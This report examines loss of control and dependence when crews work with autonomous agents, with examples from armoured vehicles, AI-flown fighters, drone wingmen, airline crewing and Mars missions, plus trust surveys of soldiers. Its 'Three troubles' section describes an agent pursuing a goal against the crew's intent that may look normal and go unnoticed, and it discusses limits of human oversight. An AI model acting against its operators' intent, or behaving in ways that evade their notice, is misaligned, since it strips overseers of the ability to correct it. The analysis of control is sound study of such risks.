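# Loss of Control and Dependence in Crews with Highly Capable Autonomous Teammates

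## What is an autonomous teammate, and what would losing control of it mean?

An autonomous teammate is a machine that does a crew member's work and chooses many of its own actions. Armed forces, airlines, shipping companies and space agencies are adding such machines to their crews to fly aircraft, look for targets or plan routes. Researchers call the result a human-autonomy team, in which people and autonomous agents depend on each other's work to reach a shared goal. Greater capability makes an agent more useful to the crew, but it can also make the agent harder to direct and its errors harder to catch, and leave the crew less able to manage without the agent.

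For example, an armoured vehicle might carry two people, a commander and a gunner, while an agent drives. The agent also searches the camera and thermal images for enemy vehicles and marks them on the gunner's screen. The commander and gunner are the operators, meaning the people who work with, direct or monitor the agent during the mission.

### From automation to teammate

Automation does a narrow, well-defined job, and its designers or operators decide in advance when and where it runs. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) describes an autonomous system as having some authority to direct its own actions and some ability to handle situations it wasn't designed for. In this report, an autonomous agent is a system that chooses its own actions toward a goal within a set domain, without step-by-step human direction. A driver program that finds its own way around a flooded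 crossing is an autonomous agent, while a device that holds the vehicle at a set speed is automation.

The line is less clear than those two cases suggest. All these machines run algorithms, and Lyons and colleagues concede that the distinction depends on the observer. In their example, a pilot sets an autopilot much as a passenger picks a floor in a lift, and trusts it with their life without worrying. The same pilot would probably be very reluctant to fly a dangerous mission with a drone in place of a trusted human wingman. The autopilot performs a rigid function that the pilot can easily check, whereas relying on the drone means giving up control and believing that it will help when needed.

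An agent needs more than autonomy to be a teammate. McNeese's *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming* lists the criteria for a set of 76 experiments. The members must work interdependently toward a common goal, and at least one agent must fill a unique role with a significant degree of agency, which is room to decide and act for itself. Lyons and colleagues add that the agent must communicate enough for people to understand what it intends, and that both sides need a shared mental model, meaning a common picture of the task, of each member's strengths and weaknesses, and of who does what.

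Most equipment fails the condition of interdependence. An infantry soldier may rely heavily on a gun, a helmet or a map, but none of these is a team member, according to *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter by a committee of the US National Academies. The agent in the vehicle and its crew depend on each other. The gunner cannot hit a target if the agent's driving keeps a hill in the way, and the agent cannot determine which hill matters until the commander gives it a goal. The agent could still fall short on communication, for instance if it marks targets reliably but gives no warning before it reverses.

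An agent need not be anyone's equal to be a teammate, and the National Academies committee explicitly rejected the idea that members of a human-AI team must match in authority or responsibility. Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of 104 studies, urge people to view AI as a genuine teammate rather than a tool, but researchers still dispute whether "teammate" is the right word and have not agreed on a definition. Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023), in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, searched the literature for a consistent one and found none. It seems safest to use "teammate" to describe the job the agent does, without assuming anything about its loyalty or understanding.

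### Two senses of autonomy

The word "autonomy" covers two properties, and an agent can have one without the other. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (2013), Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues distinguish self-sufficiency, the ability to take care of oneself, from self-directedness, freedom from outside control. An agent that can cross ten kilometres of broken ground without help is highly self-sufficient. Its self-directedness depends on whether it may pick the route or leave cover without asking, which the crew or its superiors can decide separately. A crew may well want a driver that is highly self-sufficient but has little self-directedness, so that it never needs help and never sets off without being asked.

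Problems arise when a machine's freedom to act doesn't match its competence. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more on their own than NASA let them do. A failure would have cost so much that a sizeable team of engineers managed the rovers in detail from Earth. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. They call the opposite error, giving a machine more freedom than its competence warrants, over-trust. Over-reliance is arguably the better term, because people can give a machine permission to act whether or not they trust it.

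Matching a machine's freedom to its competence is not enough. In Bradshaw and colleagues' scheme, people working around a machine with plenty of both still cannot tell what it is doing, why, or when it will finish. Making the machine better at driving or recognizing targets will not solve this problem. David Woods, one of those colleagues, calls such machines "strong silent automation".

Both properties also depend on the situation. A thermostat can manage on its own indoors, but not outdoors in Antarctica. The National Academies committee therefore asks, of any claim of autonomy, from whom the system is autonomous and what it is autonomous to do. A spacecraft that shuts itself down into "safe mode" when it detects a fault is highly autonomous for that one act, while a soldier who may take an action only on a direct order has very little autonomy for that action.

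This is why a single scale of autonomy is misleading. Engineers have long used such scales, which run from full manual control to a computer that acts and ignores the human. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended dropping the debate over how to define the levels. In a passage quoted by Bradshaw and colleagues, it reasoned that a mission consists of many functions, some of them running at once, and that each can have its own division of work between person and computer. For example, the agent in the vehicle would have no single level of autonomy if it could drive freely but needed the gunner's approval for every target it reported to other vehicles.

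### In, on and off the loop

People often describe supervision by where the person stands relative to a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. A person in the loop must approve an action before the agent takes it. A person on the loop watches the agent act and can step in. When people are off the loop, nobody supervises the action while it happens.

*Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) describes a target-identification experiment built around four settings that fit the vehicle well. Under the manual setting, the gunner identifies each target unaided. Under advice, the agent suggests an identification and the gunner decides. Under consent, the agent makes a decision and waits for the gunner to approve it. Under veto, the agent goes ahead unless the gunner stops it in time. Although the step from consent to veto looks small on a screen, it moves the gunner from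 in the loop to on the loop, because the agent now acts if the gunner doesn't respond.

Letting a system operate without human supervision can be the sensible choice. NASA designed its Remote Agent software to run distant spacecraft on its own because signals take too long to reach Earth and return for ground controllers to deal with an urgent problem.

An operator is *out* of the loop when they have lost the practice or the situation awareness needed to step in. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next. A gunner who has watched the agent label targets correctly for three hours may be out of the loop even though the rules still class them as on the loop.

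Approval in advance offers less protection than it appears to. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) describes systems in which a person's only job is to approve what the computer has already worked out. That person gives an essentially automated process the appearance of human oversight.

### Control, oversight and the conditions for both

Manheim and Homewood also distinguish control from oversight, which laws and policies often conflate. They take their definition of control from research on company boards: "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". People exercise control before or during operation to prevent failures. Oversight works mostly through later review, or at the level of management and policy, and aims to detect, correct or deter failures. A speed limiter, a forbidden zone on the agent's map and the commander's stop switch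 are means of control, while a review of the driving logs back at base is oversight. An alarm that flags odd behaviour is close to the border between the two. Manheim and Homewood class it as oversight, but it can prevent a failure only if somebody has a control to use when it sounds.

To control a machine, someone must either define beforehand what it may and may not do or judge its actions in real time. Engineers routinely do the former. A fuel injector pump runs far too fast for human supervision, but this is not a problem because its designers know the whole system and every state it can enter. Where the context changes or the scope of action stays open, limits set beforehand will have gaps, and people must judge in the moment. Both methods are difficult in an armoured vehicle in combat, because nobody can list in advance everything its driver should avoid, and the two people who could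 judge on the spot are busy fighting.

Military policy writers ask for meaningful human control, the requirement that people have enough understanding, time and power over a system to be responsible for its effects. Boardman and Butcher, in work for a NATO group that the National Academies committee summarises, divided this into five conditions. The person needs freedom of choice, the ability to affect what the system does, time to engage with it and change its behaviour, sufficient understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict both the system's behaviour and the effects of the environment. The commander's stop switch meets the second condition but doesn't help with time, understanding or prediction, which a fast and capable agent makes harder to achieve.

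### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the belief that an agent will help one reach a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting the agent's advice or leaving a task to it. People often rely on what they trust, but trust does not always predict reliance. Lyons and colleagues cite an experiment with a program that proposed new routes for an uncrewed aircraft. When participants could see the reasons for a proposed change, they complied twice as often, and their trust no longer correlated with their compliance. Plausibly, they were now judging the reasons, and their general opinion of the program mattered less.

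Group Captain G. A. Miller of the Royal Air Force described an older case in a keynote speech published in *The Human-Electronic Crew* (Taylor and Reising, 1995). As a Tornado squadron commander, Miller let crews fly low through poor weather on terrain-following radar because the pilot could monitor the system and override it. Miller would not have trusted the electronics alone. The crews relied on the radar every time, but Miller trusted the radar and the pilot together. A questionnaire that asked only about trust in the radar would have missed the pilot's supervision, which made the flights acceptable.

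Over-reliance means relying on an agent where it is wrong or unfit for the task, and under-reliance means failing to rely on it where it is right. Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice and neglect contrary evidence, can lead to over-reliance, as when the gunner accepts the label "enemy" on a vehicle whose markings are plainly visible. Trust calibration is the effort to match trust and reliance to what the agent can do in the situation at hand.

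### Three troubles

People use the phrase "losing control" for several different situations, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Suppose the agent detects a missile launch and reverses hard toward cover, as its designers intended, while two infantry soldiers are sheltering behind the vehicle. The commander has a stop switch and the authority to use it, but was looking at the gunner's screen and needs three seconds to understand what is happening. The vehicle will reach the soldiers in two seconds. Although nothing has malfunctioned and nobody has disobeyed an order, the crew has lost control in the strict sense, because it can no longer direct, correct or stop the agent in time, whatever its formal authority.

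On another day, dust blocks the cameras and the agent stops working. The commander has plenty of time to switch it off, but neither the commander nor the gunner has driven the vehicle since basic training, and they cannot get it out of the valley. This is dependence, which means that a crew can no longer do the task acceptably without the agent. A dependent crew can still have perfect control of the agent, but dependence indirectly weakens that control because a crew will hesitate to switch off something it cannot replace.

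A crew also loses control when the agent acts against the crew's intent and the crew cannot notice or correct the action in time. Suppose the commander orders a quick approach to a ridge, and the agent takes the fastest route, through a village that any human driver would have known to avoid. The crew may have ample time to stop it, but only if somebody notices. Strange behavior is not a reliable sign that an agent is working against the crew's intent. Lyons and colleagues describe agents that taught themselves a cooperative video game and learned to spin their spaceships as they flew, which was useless but did not hinder the human players. An agent with the wrong goal may drive quite normally most of the time.

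A longer warning before the vehicle moves would help in the reversing case, and regular driving practice would help in the dust, but neither would show the commander which route the agent will prefer. These problems also make each other worse. A crew that can drive loses little by switching off an agent that has misread an order, but for a crew that cannot, switching it off may be more dangerous than leaving it on.

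### Forty years of the same questions

Military researchers recognised much of this early. Taylor and Reising trace the idea of an "electronic crewmember" to the film *Star Wars*, in which a pilot and a robot fly together. The US Pilot's Associate programme, which ran from 1985 to 1992, tried to build a very simplified version of the robot's intelligence into a fighter cockpit. France, Britain and Germany had similar projects. In 1987, US Air Force representatives described sharing work between a pilot and an electronic crew member at two British meetings. Both audiences raised similar questions about whether the pilot was always in charge, whether the two could really be called a team, and why a pilot was needed at all.

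Those exchanges led to Human-Electronic Crew workshops in 1988, 1990, 1994 and 1997, which brought together aircrew, cockpit designers and artificial intelligence specialists. The organisers of the 1994 meeting, in Cambridge, set five questions. Two were whether there are decisions or actions that the human-electronic team should never be trusted with, and what oversight checks to place on the team. The other three were whether development work was addressing teamwork, how the team should communicate with higher authorities, and what else might decide whether the idea worked in service.

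Miller's keynote treated command as the easy issue, arguing that aircrew must be in charge because computers cannot match human improvisation. Miller was more concerned about skill. Thirty years earlier, Miller said, pilots had expected the unexpected and been ready to take over. Many younger pilots feared it and were unsure how they would react, having learned to trust the automatic systems, in some cases more than their own judgement.

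The discussion groups did not take up that warning. Their list of 41 issues omits the question of which decisions to withhold from the team, and it places how to keep the human from getting out of the loop in the lowest of three priority bands. One group considered complacency and reasoned that it threatens poorly designed systems, those that put the pilot in a supervisory role. Since everyone intended the pilot to be in control, the group concluded that complacency "ought not to be a major problem". This argument is weak because the designers' intention is not evidence of what pilots will be able to do after years of flying with the system. A highly capable agent also tends to leave its crew in a supervisory role.

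By then, others were treating control and dependence as a pair. The dblp bibliography lists a 1997 conference paper by Erik Hollnagel, *Control Versus Dependence*, on how to divide functions between people and machines, followed directly by a paper by Taylor on human-electronic crews. In 2018, participants at HFM-300, a NATO symposium on human-autonomy teaming, warned of over-dependence on the agents, among other dangers.

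## What does a crew gain from an autonomous member?

Armed forces kept funding electronic crew members despite such warnings. A machine by its nature has no life to lose and doesn't get tired, but it is much harder to establish whether a crew and an agent together do better work than either could alone.

### The case for an electronic crew member

Much of the argument for an autonomous member is that it can take on dangerous jobs in place of people. *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams* (Ryseff, 2024) lists jobs that US planners would like to hand over. The Army wants machines to do dangerous reconnaissance and breach obstacles, so that it stops trading "blood for first contact". Wargamers have used drone aircraft as decoys, as jammers, and to send signals that reveal the sender's position. The Navy hopes to use machines to clear mines and deliver supplies under threat. In the armoured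 vehicle, the agent could send a small robot over the ridge first. If a missile hits the robot, the crew loses a machine and learns where the missile came from.

An autonomous member also gives a crew endurance and speed. A gunner who searches thermal images for eight hours gets worse at it, while the agent searches the last image as thoroughly as the first. Ryseff adds that machines often do better than people at sifting huge quantities of data, at repetitive work that demands accuracy, and at tasks that require a faster response than a person can give. Programs that play computer strategy games can coordinate thousands of scattered units toward one goal, which no human player can do.

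An autonomous agent can also continue its mission when its radio link fails or when signals arrive too late to be useful. A remotely piloted drone needs that link at every moment, so an enemy can put it out of action by jamming the link. The agent is valuable because it keeps working when the crew cannot reach it, but in that situation the crew has, in the strict sense, lost control of it.

Ryseff doubts that any of this would transform warfare if robots merely did the same jobs as soldiers. The larger gain should come from complementary skills, and Ryseff's example is an agent that looks for hidden bombs. Developers find it easiest to train such an agent on badly camouflaged bombs, which soldiers find anyway. Suppose a road has 100 bombs and soldiers find 70 of them. An agent that finds 80, including 68 that the soldiers also find, raises the team's total to 82. A different agent finds only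 25, but they are all bombs that the soldiers miss, and the total rises to 95. Judged alone, the second agent looks far worse. (The sums ignore false alarms, which could change the answer.)

### Fewer soldiers per machine

Armies also want agents because they expect to have more machines than people to run them. Lane and Rexwinkle (2023) express this as a crew-to-system ratio in *Human Autonomy Teaming & the Information for Mixed Squads Laboratory*, a set of US Army Research Laboratory slides. An Abrams tank has a crew of four, so its ratio is 4:1. For the Next Generation Combat Vehicle, the Army's programme of future armoured vehicles, they expect less than one soldier per system, with the ratio continuing to fall as new equipment arrives. They compare a traditional platoon of 16 soldiers with a future one of 12 to 14 soldiers and six uncrewed ground vehicles.

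Lane and Rexwinkle count software agents as systems, along with vehicles and drones, so installing another program lowers the ratio of soldiers to systems even if the soldiers and vehicles stay the same. The fall from 4:1 to below 1:1 comes mostly from the systems that the Army adds, and doesn't mean that one soldier will do the work of four. The number of soldiers in the platoon drops by only an eighth to a quarter.

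Somebody still has to supervise those machines, and roboticists call the number of robots that one person can manage the fan-out. If an agent works unattended for *N* minutes and then needs *I* minutes of attention, one person can serve at most (*N* + *I*) / *I* agents. An agent that needs one minute of help after every nine minutes alone allows a fan-out of ten. If the fighting becomes confusing and the agent needs a minute of help after every two minutes alone, the fan-out drops to three. Even three is optimistic, because the formula assumes that the agents need help one at a time, and in an ambush they would all need it at once.

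Lane and Rexwinkle recognise the problem and want to limit the burden of control and oversight on soldiers. They also state that a lower ratio should not lead to poorer performance, which is a design goal rather than a finding. To work toward it, the laboratory built 14 crew stations with the same controls as the real vehicle, where a platoon can practise against unscripted human opponents.

### What agents have flown

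Aviation offers better evidence, because agents have now flown real fighters. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, ran the Air Combat Evolution programme to find out whether pilots could trust an agent in a dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft. *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (Defense News, 2024) reports that agents first fought human pilots in a simulator and won all five fights. Those agents had not yet learned to follow safety rules, including those that prevent damage to the aircraft. A human pilot who follows such rules has fewer moves available, so the score probably overstates the agents' skill.

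The programme then moved to the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified F-16. Flights with agents at the controls began in December 2022, and in September 2023 the aircraft flew against a human-piloted F-16 for two weeks. The agent flew defensively at first and later made nose-to-nose passes within 2,000 feet of the other jet at up to 1,200 miles per hour. It chose its manoeuvres from moment to moment. Two pilots in the cockpit monitored it, decided which of several agents should fly, and could switch it off. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that they never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights.

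That record is encouraging but small, with 21 test flights in all. Even if no pilot had intervened on any of them, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about one intervention in every eight flights. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the programme, so the flights tested several versions of the agent. Officials declined to tell reporters how often the agent beat the human pilot. The programme's manager, Ryan Hefron, said the purpose was to show that such agents could be tested safely. The flights support that claim, but they are weak evidence that an agent fights better than a person in a real aircraft.

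In May 2024, the Air Force was confident enough in an AI agent to let it fly a fighter jet with Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, in the front seat. The agent pursued another jet at more than 550 miles an hour (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*).

In later tests, agents relied less on simulated information about the target's location. In April 2026, an infrared sensor on the X-62A tracked a real T-38 jet and fed its data to the agent, which flew 27 intercepts in eight flights (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*). A parallel project tested rules that stop an agent from exceeding limits set by its operators.

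DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent had also flown a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit. A pilot stays in the cockpit to monitor the agent and can switch between human and AI control. The next step is combat beyond visual range with several aircraft, where pilots rely mostly on sensors and missiles. James Valpiani, who managed the work, conceded that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of AI in the confusion of war.

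### Drone wingmen

Collaborative Combat Aircraft are jet-powered drones that the US Air Force wants to send into battle alongside crewed fighters. They have no pilot on board who could take over. In June 2026 the Air Force chose General Atomics and Anduril to build the first ones, according to *Air Force picks General Atomics, Anduril to build first CCA drone wingmen* (Mehta and Marrow, 2026). Three firms were still competing to supply the software that flies them. The Air Force wants each drone to cost about a third as much as an F-35 fighter, or under $30 million. At that price a commander can risk a drone where they would not risk a pilot, though losing one would still be expensive. The Air Force plans to buy at least 500 by 2032, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026).

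Wingman drones have to make many of their own decisions because the fighter pilot is already busy. The pilot's tasks already include flying the fighter, managing sensor data, judging threats and deciding when to release weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone* (2026). Flying a second aircraft by hand as well is nearly impossible.

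The Air Force approached the arrangement in stages. In a test reported in February 2026, an F-22 pilot directed an older drone, the MQ-20 Avenger. The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) lists the orders, which included moving a waypoint, flying a combat air patrol and carrying out a simulated attack. The patrol order leaves the drone more to decide than a moved waypoint does, because the drone must work out its own turns, speeds and timing. *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that Anduril's YFQ-44A fired its first air-to-air missile in July. The YFQ-44A and the other new drone also flew beside crewed fighters that summer, but the fighters did not control them.

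That changed in early October 2026, when an F-22 pilot took control of a YFQ-44A in flight. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) quotes the Air Force comparing the pilot to a quarterback, who calls the plays in American football. The pilot decided what the drone should achieve and issued "high-level tactical directives". The drone's software decided how to fly the manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks that followed. In the terms introduced earlier, the agent had considerable self-sufficiency but little self-directedness, since the pilot set its goals.

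Progress since then has been quick. In November, several of the drones flew in formation and practised air combat beyond visual range using Shield AI's Hivemind software (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). General Atomics' YFQ-42A fired its first missile later that month. Rogoway reports that earlier flights with inert weapons had checked that the aircraft carried out its operator's commands precisely. Those checks matter a great deal for a weapon, but they test whether it obeys clear orders, and a drone in combat will also receive vague or outdated ones.

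The U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes an exercise in which ordinary operators, not test pilots or engineers, ran every YFQ-44A flight. It calls these aircraft a "force multiplier" that extends the reach of crewed fighters and helps them survive. The claim is plausible, but testing it properly would require crews to fly the same missions with and without the drones and to compare losses, kills and workload. The flights so far show that a pilot can direct a drone, which is necessary for the benefit, but they don't measure how large the benefit is or whether it exists.

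### General-purpose models as crew members

Engineers trained or programmed all of those agents for flying. A crew might prefer one that can also read a manual, talk about a plan and diagnose a fault. General-purpose AI models, which learn from huge amounts of text and images, are the obvious candidates, and they are quickly becoming better agents. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), the evaluation group METR estimates that the best public models succeed half the time on tasks, mostly in software, that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour.

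A crew would need far better than even odds, however, and driving is not software work. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested general-purpose models on ten tasks using a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That is remarkable for a system not built to control robots, but nowhere near good enough for an armoured vehicle with infantry around it. It would be unwise to plan on this gap lasting, given the pace of change. For now, such a model seems better suited to the crew's planning and paperwork than to driving.

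### Do teams beat their members?

Lane and Rexwinkle state the Army's goal as "capability beyond what either the Soldier or Autonomy can do on its own". Many supporters assume that a human and a machine together will achieve this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested that assumption with a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments. They registered their method in advance and searched for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023. They found 106 experiments, with 370 separate results, that met their requirement of reporting how well people, the AI and the two together performed.

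The measure was Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. A *g* of zero means no difference, and a negative value here means the team did worse. The main comparison is demanding because the team has to beat whichever member performed better alone.

| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| Team against the better of human or AI alone | −0.23 |
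| Team against human alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better member, decision tasks | −0.27 |
| Team against the better member, creative tasks | +0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |
| Team against the better member, where humans alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| Team against the better member, where the AI alone beat humans | −0.54 |

On average, the teams did slightly but significantly worse than their better member, though results varied widely between experiments. In one experiment, people sorting pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone, the AI was right 73% of the time, and together they reached 90%. In another, which involved spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the team 69%.

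This is probably because people who are better at a task are also better at telling when the AI is wrong. Those who identified birds well could judge when to follow the AI's advice. People who could barely tell a fake review from a real one had no good basis for overruling the AI, and they often replaced a right answer with a wrong one when they did.

This is uncomfortable for crews because more tasks will fall into the last row of the table as agents become more capable. The experiments date from before mid-2023, and AI has improved a great deal since. An agent that identifies vehicles slightly less accurately than the gunner may be a good partner, but if its successor is much more accurate than the gunner, the gunner's corrections could start to introduce more errors than they fix.

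Whether that is a reason to reject the agent depends on the alternative. A crew deciding whether to accept one should compare the team with people working alone, and the team's gain over them is substantial. If a defence ministry is deciding whether to keep a person involved in decisions, it should compare the team with its better member, and the machine alone often outperforms the team. Ryseff expects the Pentagon to face a dilemma here. If mixed teams underperform the machine alone, its leaders must either let the machine act without human oversight or give up an advantage to less scrupulous opponents.

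The results also apply only partly to real crews. In most of the experiments, a person and an AI worked on the same question, and the person chose the final answer after getting the AI's advice. Very few experiments divided the work beforehand so that each did a different part. A crew whose agent drives while the gunner shoots gains mainly from that kind of division, and it can gain even if nobody in the vehicle drives better than the agent. The meta-analysis therefore applies well to target identification with an agent's advice but poorly to the value of having a driver at all.

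*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) challenges the pessimistic reading. It reanalysed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and argues that most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn. Teams did relatively better in studies that told participants after each attempt whether the answer was right. Explanations from the AI tended to help when participants also got this feedback, and were associated with worse results when they didn't. The reanalysis isn't an independent replication, because it uses the same experiments, and the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways too. Still, the idea is sensible, and it suggests that a crew should gain more in training, where instructors can reveal which targets were real, than in combat, where it may never find out.

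### Can an agent take a pilot's seat?

So far the agent has been added to the crew or has flown its own aircraft, but airlines have also considered using automation to replace a crew member. Their motive is largely cost, since airline pilots, unlike military pilots, don't face enemy fire. Long flights carry a third or fourth pilot so that at least two can be at the controls while another sleeps. Under proposed extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would monitor the cruise alone while the other rests, and both would be at the controls for landing. Some flights could then carry two pilots instead of three. In single-pilot operations, one pilot would fly the whole trip.

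The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of both ideas from a consortium led by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre and published the results in 2025. The researchers concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that a lone pilot in the cruise would be as safe as two. A lone pilot can fall ill, fall asleep or need the toilet, and waking the other pilot is a slow remedy because people think poorly for some minutes after deep sleep. The researchers also worried about errors, which a second pilot often catches by watching.

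Aviation regulators put the burden of proof on whoever wants a change, and the supporters of reduced crews could not meet it. Their failure does not prove that reduced crews would cause more accidents. The standard seems right for an activity that is already so safe. It is also much stricter than the standard for a drone wingman, which only has to be better than going into battle without one.

Pilots' unions had opposed the idea from the start. The European Cockpit Association campaigned against it under the slogan "One Means None", and the Air Line Pilots Association in North America took the same position. They argue that two pilots share the work in an emergency, check each other's decisions and bring different experience to a problem that no designer foresaw. They also accuse manufacturers and airlines of putting savings ahead of safety. Their opposition alone would not be strong evidence,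 since unions exist partly to protect jobs, but the EASA study identified many of the same hazards, and its researchers had no cockpit jobs to protect.

Automation can already do some of the second pilot's job. Garmin's Autoland, which US regulators first approved in 2020 for certain small aircraft, can choose an airport and land there if the pilot collapses. A comparable system on an airliner would weaken the argument that a second pilot is needed in case the first suddenly falls ill. It would help much less when a healthy pilot has misunderstood the situation, because the agent would have to recognise the misunderstanding and persuade the pilot of it. The case for replacing an airliner's second pilot therefore depends on whether an agent can be a good colleague to a pilot who is awake, which is harder than landing an aircraft.

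### Spaceflight

An airline can keep the second pilot, but on a journey to Mars, most of the people an agent would replace are on Earth. Astronauts near Earth depend on ground controllers who watch the spacecraft's systems and work out what to do when something breaks. After an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 in 1970, engineers in Houston designed an air filter adapter from materials on board and talked the crew through building it. The spacecraft was near the Moon, so a radio signal took little more than a second to arrive.

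A signal to Mars takes between about 3 and 22 minutes each way, depending on where the two planets are. A question and its answer could take three quarters of an hour, not counting the time people on Earth need to think. Roughly every two years, the Sun also comes between the planets and disrupts communication for about two weeks. The crew could still consult Earth about a slow fault, but in a fire or a leak it would have to rely on the knowledge it had on board.

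Sending more specialists is a poor solution because every extra astronaut needs air, water and food for a trip of two years or more. A small crew cannot match the combined expertise of a control centre, so an agent that can diagnose faults is much harder to replace with human expertise on such a trip than in an airliner. The EASA standard of being as safe as a second pilot makes little sense when the alternative is an answer from the control centre that arrives after the crew has run out of air. The crew would still have to judge whether the agent's diagnosis was right, and would have to learn how before leaving Earth.

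## Do operators want an autonomous crew member?

In surveys, most soldiers and officers accept an autonomous agent that helps them under human supervision, but they are much less willing to work with one that kills on its own authority. Airline pilots mostly reject one that replaces a fellow pilot. Soldiers' attitudes matter because an armed force cannot easily make them use a robot. Galliott and Wyatt (2020), in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, warn that soldiers who don't trust such a machine are likely to ignore it or leave it behind, whatever doctrine prescribes.

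### Lethal force and human supervision

Galliott and Wyatt surveyed more than 800 trainee officers, nearly all aged 18 to 24, at the Australian Defence Force Academy in early 2019. The officers rated how willing they would be to deploy in a team "involving robots to achieve a combat mission", for four robots of increasing independence.

About 94% were willing or somewhat willing to deploy with a robot if a human operator controlled every function, and about 87% if the robot could perform some preprogrammed functions by itself. Support dropped to 52% for a robot that could use force in predefined areas according to preprogrammed decisions. Only 13% said they were willing to deploy with a fully autonomous weapon, not counting those who were "somewhat willing".

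Galliott and Wyatt found that 42% of navy trainees, 48% of army trainees and 50% of air force trainees were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy alongside fully autonomous weapons. They conclude that a significant majority would be unwilling, but the overall share is at most half unless it includes trainees who were unsure.

The trainees may also have imagined that a more independent robot would shoot less accurately or kill more civilians, and the survey could not separate these worries. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) separated them in an experiment with nearly 100 senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. In October 2023, the officers imagined a large war in which US Army forces use a new AI technology against an equally strong enemy. Each officer read nine randomly generated descriptions of the technology, which varied in nine features, including its purpose,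 its precision, its autonomy and the number of civilians killed. They rated their trust in each version from 1 (strongly distrust) to 5 (strongly trust).

Lushenko rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, so 0.5 is neutral. Each figure below is the average rating of all the descriptions that included that feature.

| Feature of the technology | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Maximum precision | 0.70 |
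| Moderate precision (the lowest level offered) | 0.59 |
| Used to collect intelligence | 0.68 |
| Human and machine share control | 0.68 |
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| High contribution to the mission | 0.67 |
| International regulation | 0.67 |
| US regulation | 0.66 |
| Fewest friendly soldiers saved | 0.58 |
| Most civilian deaths | 0.47 |

The officers trusted shared control more than either full autonomy or a manually operated system, so they apparently wanted the machine to do some of the work. Full autonomy was least welcome in strikes, where it lowered trust by about 0.12. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," but accepted that AI would be a big part of the future.

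The officers' trust scores are fairly positive, although Lushenko emphasises their scepticism. Average trust was above neutral even for full autonomy and fell below neutral only at the highest level of civilian deaths, so it seems more accurate to call these officers conditional supporters. They read about a technology that Army forces use in a war, so their answers are probably more relevant to crews than Lushenko suggests by presenting the results as evidence about strategic decisions, such as whether to go to war.

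### Accuracy, casualties and the law

Civilian deaths reduced the officers' trust more than autonomy did. Trust fell by 0.31 from the fewest civilian deaths to the most, and by 0.09 from shared control to full autonomy. One officer would accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many US soldiers, but on average the number of civilians killed influenced the officers more than the number of soldiers saved.

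Protection mattered to the Australian trainees too. Between 83% and 89% rated reducing harm to their own forces, to allies and to civilians as important benefits of autonomous systems. Less than 12% said the same of reducing harm to enemy combatants, which Galliott and Wyatt take as a sign that the trainees need more ethics teaching. Only 27% rated lower costs as important, so defence planners who want agents to save money will need a different argument to persuade the people who will deploy with them.

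Most of the trainees rated inaccurate targeting (86%), safety (83%) and loss of human control (76%) as important risks. Fewer (59%) said the same about accountability, meaning who would answer for the machine's actions.

Soldiers made more specific demands of engineers in Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems*. Researchers at the US Army's Armaments Center collected four questionnaires from mostly American soldiers, at field exercises and online, between December 2023 and September 2024. In the largest, 140 people rated statements about robots on the battlefield. In another, 88 wrote free-text answers about fully autonomous lethal weapons.

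In the written answers, soldiers required at least 90% accuracy in telling friend from foe. Some wanted 100% accuracy in recognising friendly forces and civilians, with no chance of friendly fire. They also wanted the weapon to show its status and explain how it reached its output, and to be able to control it at every step from finding a target to striking it. They considered an emergency stop especially important for preventing friendly fire and civilian casualties.

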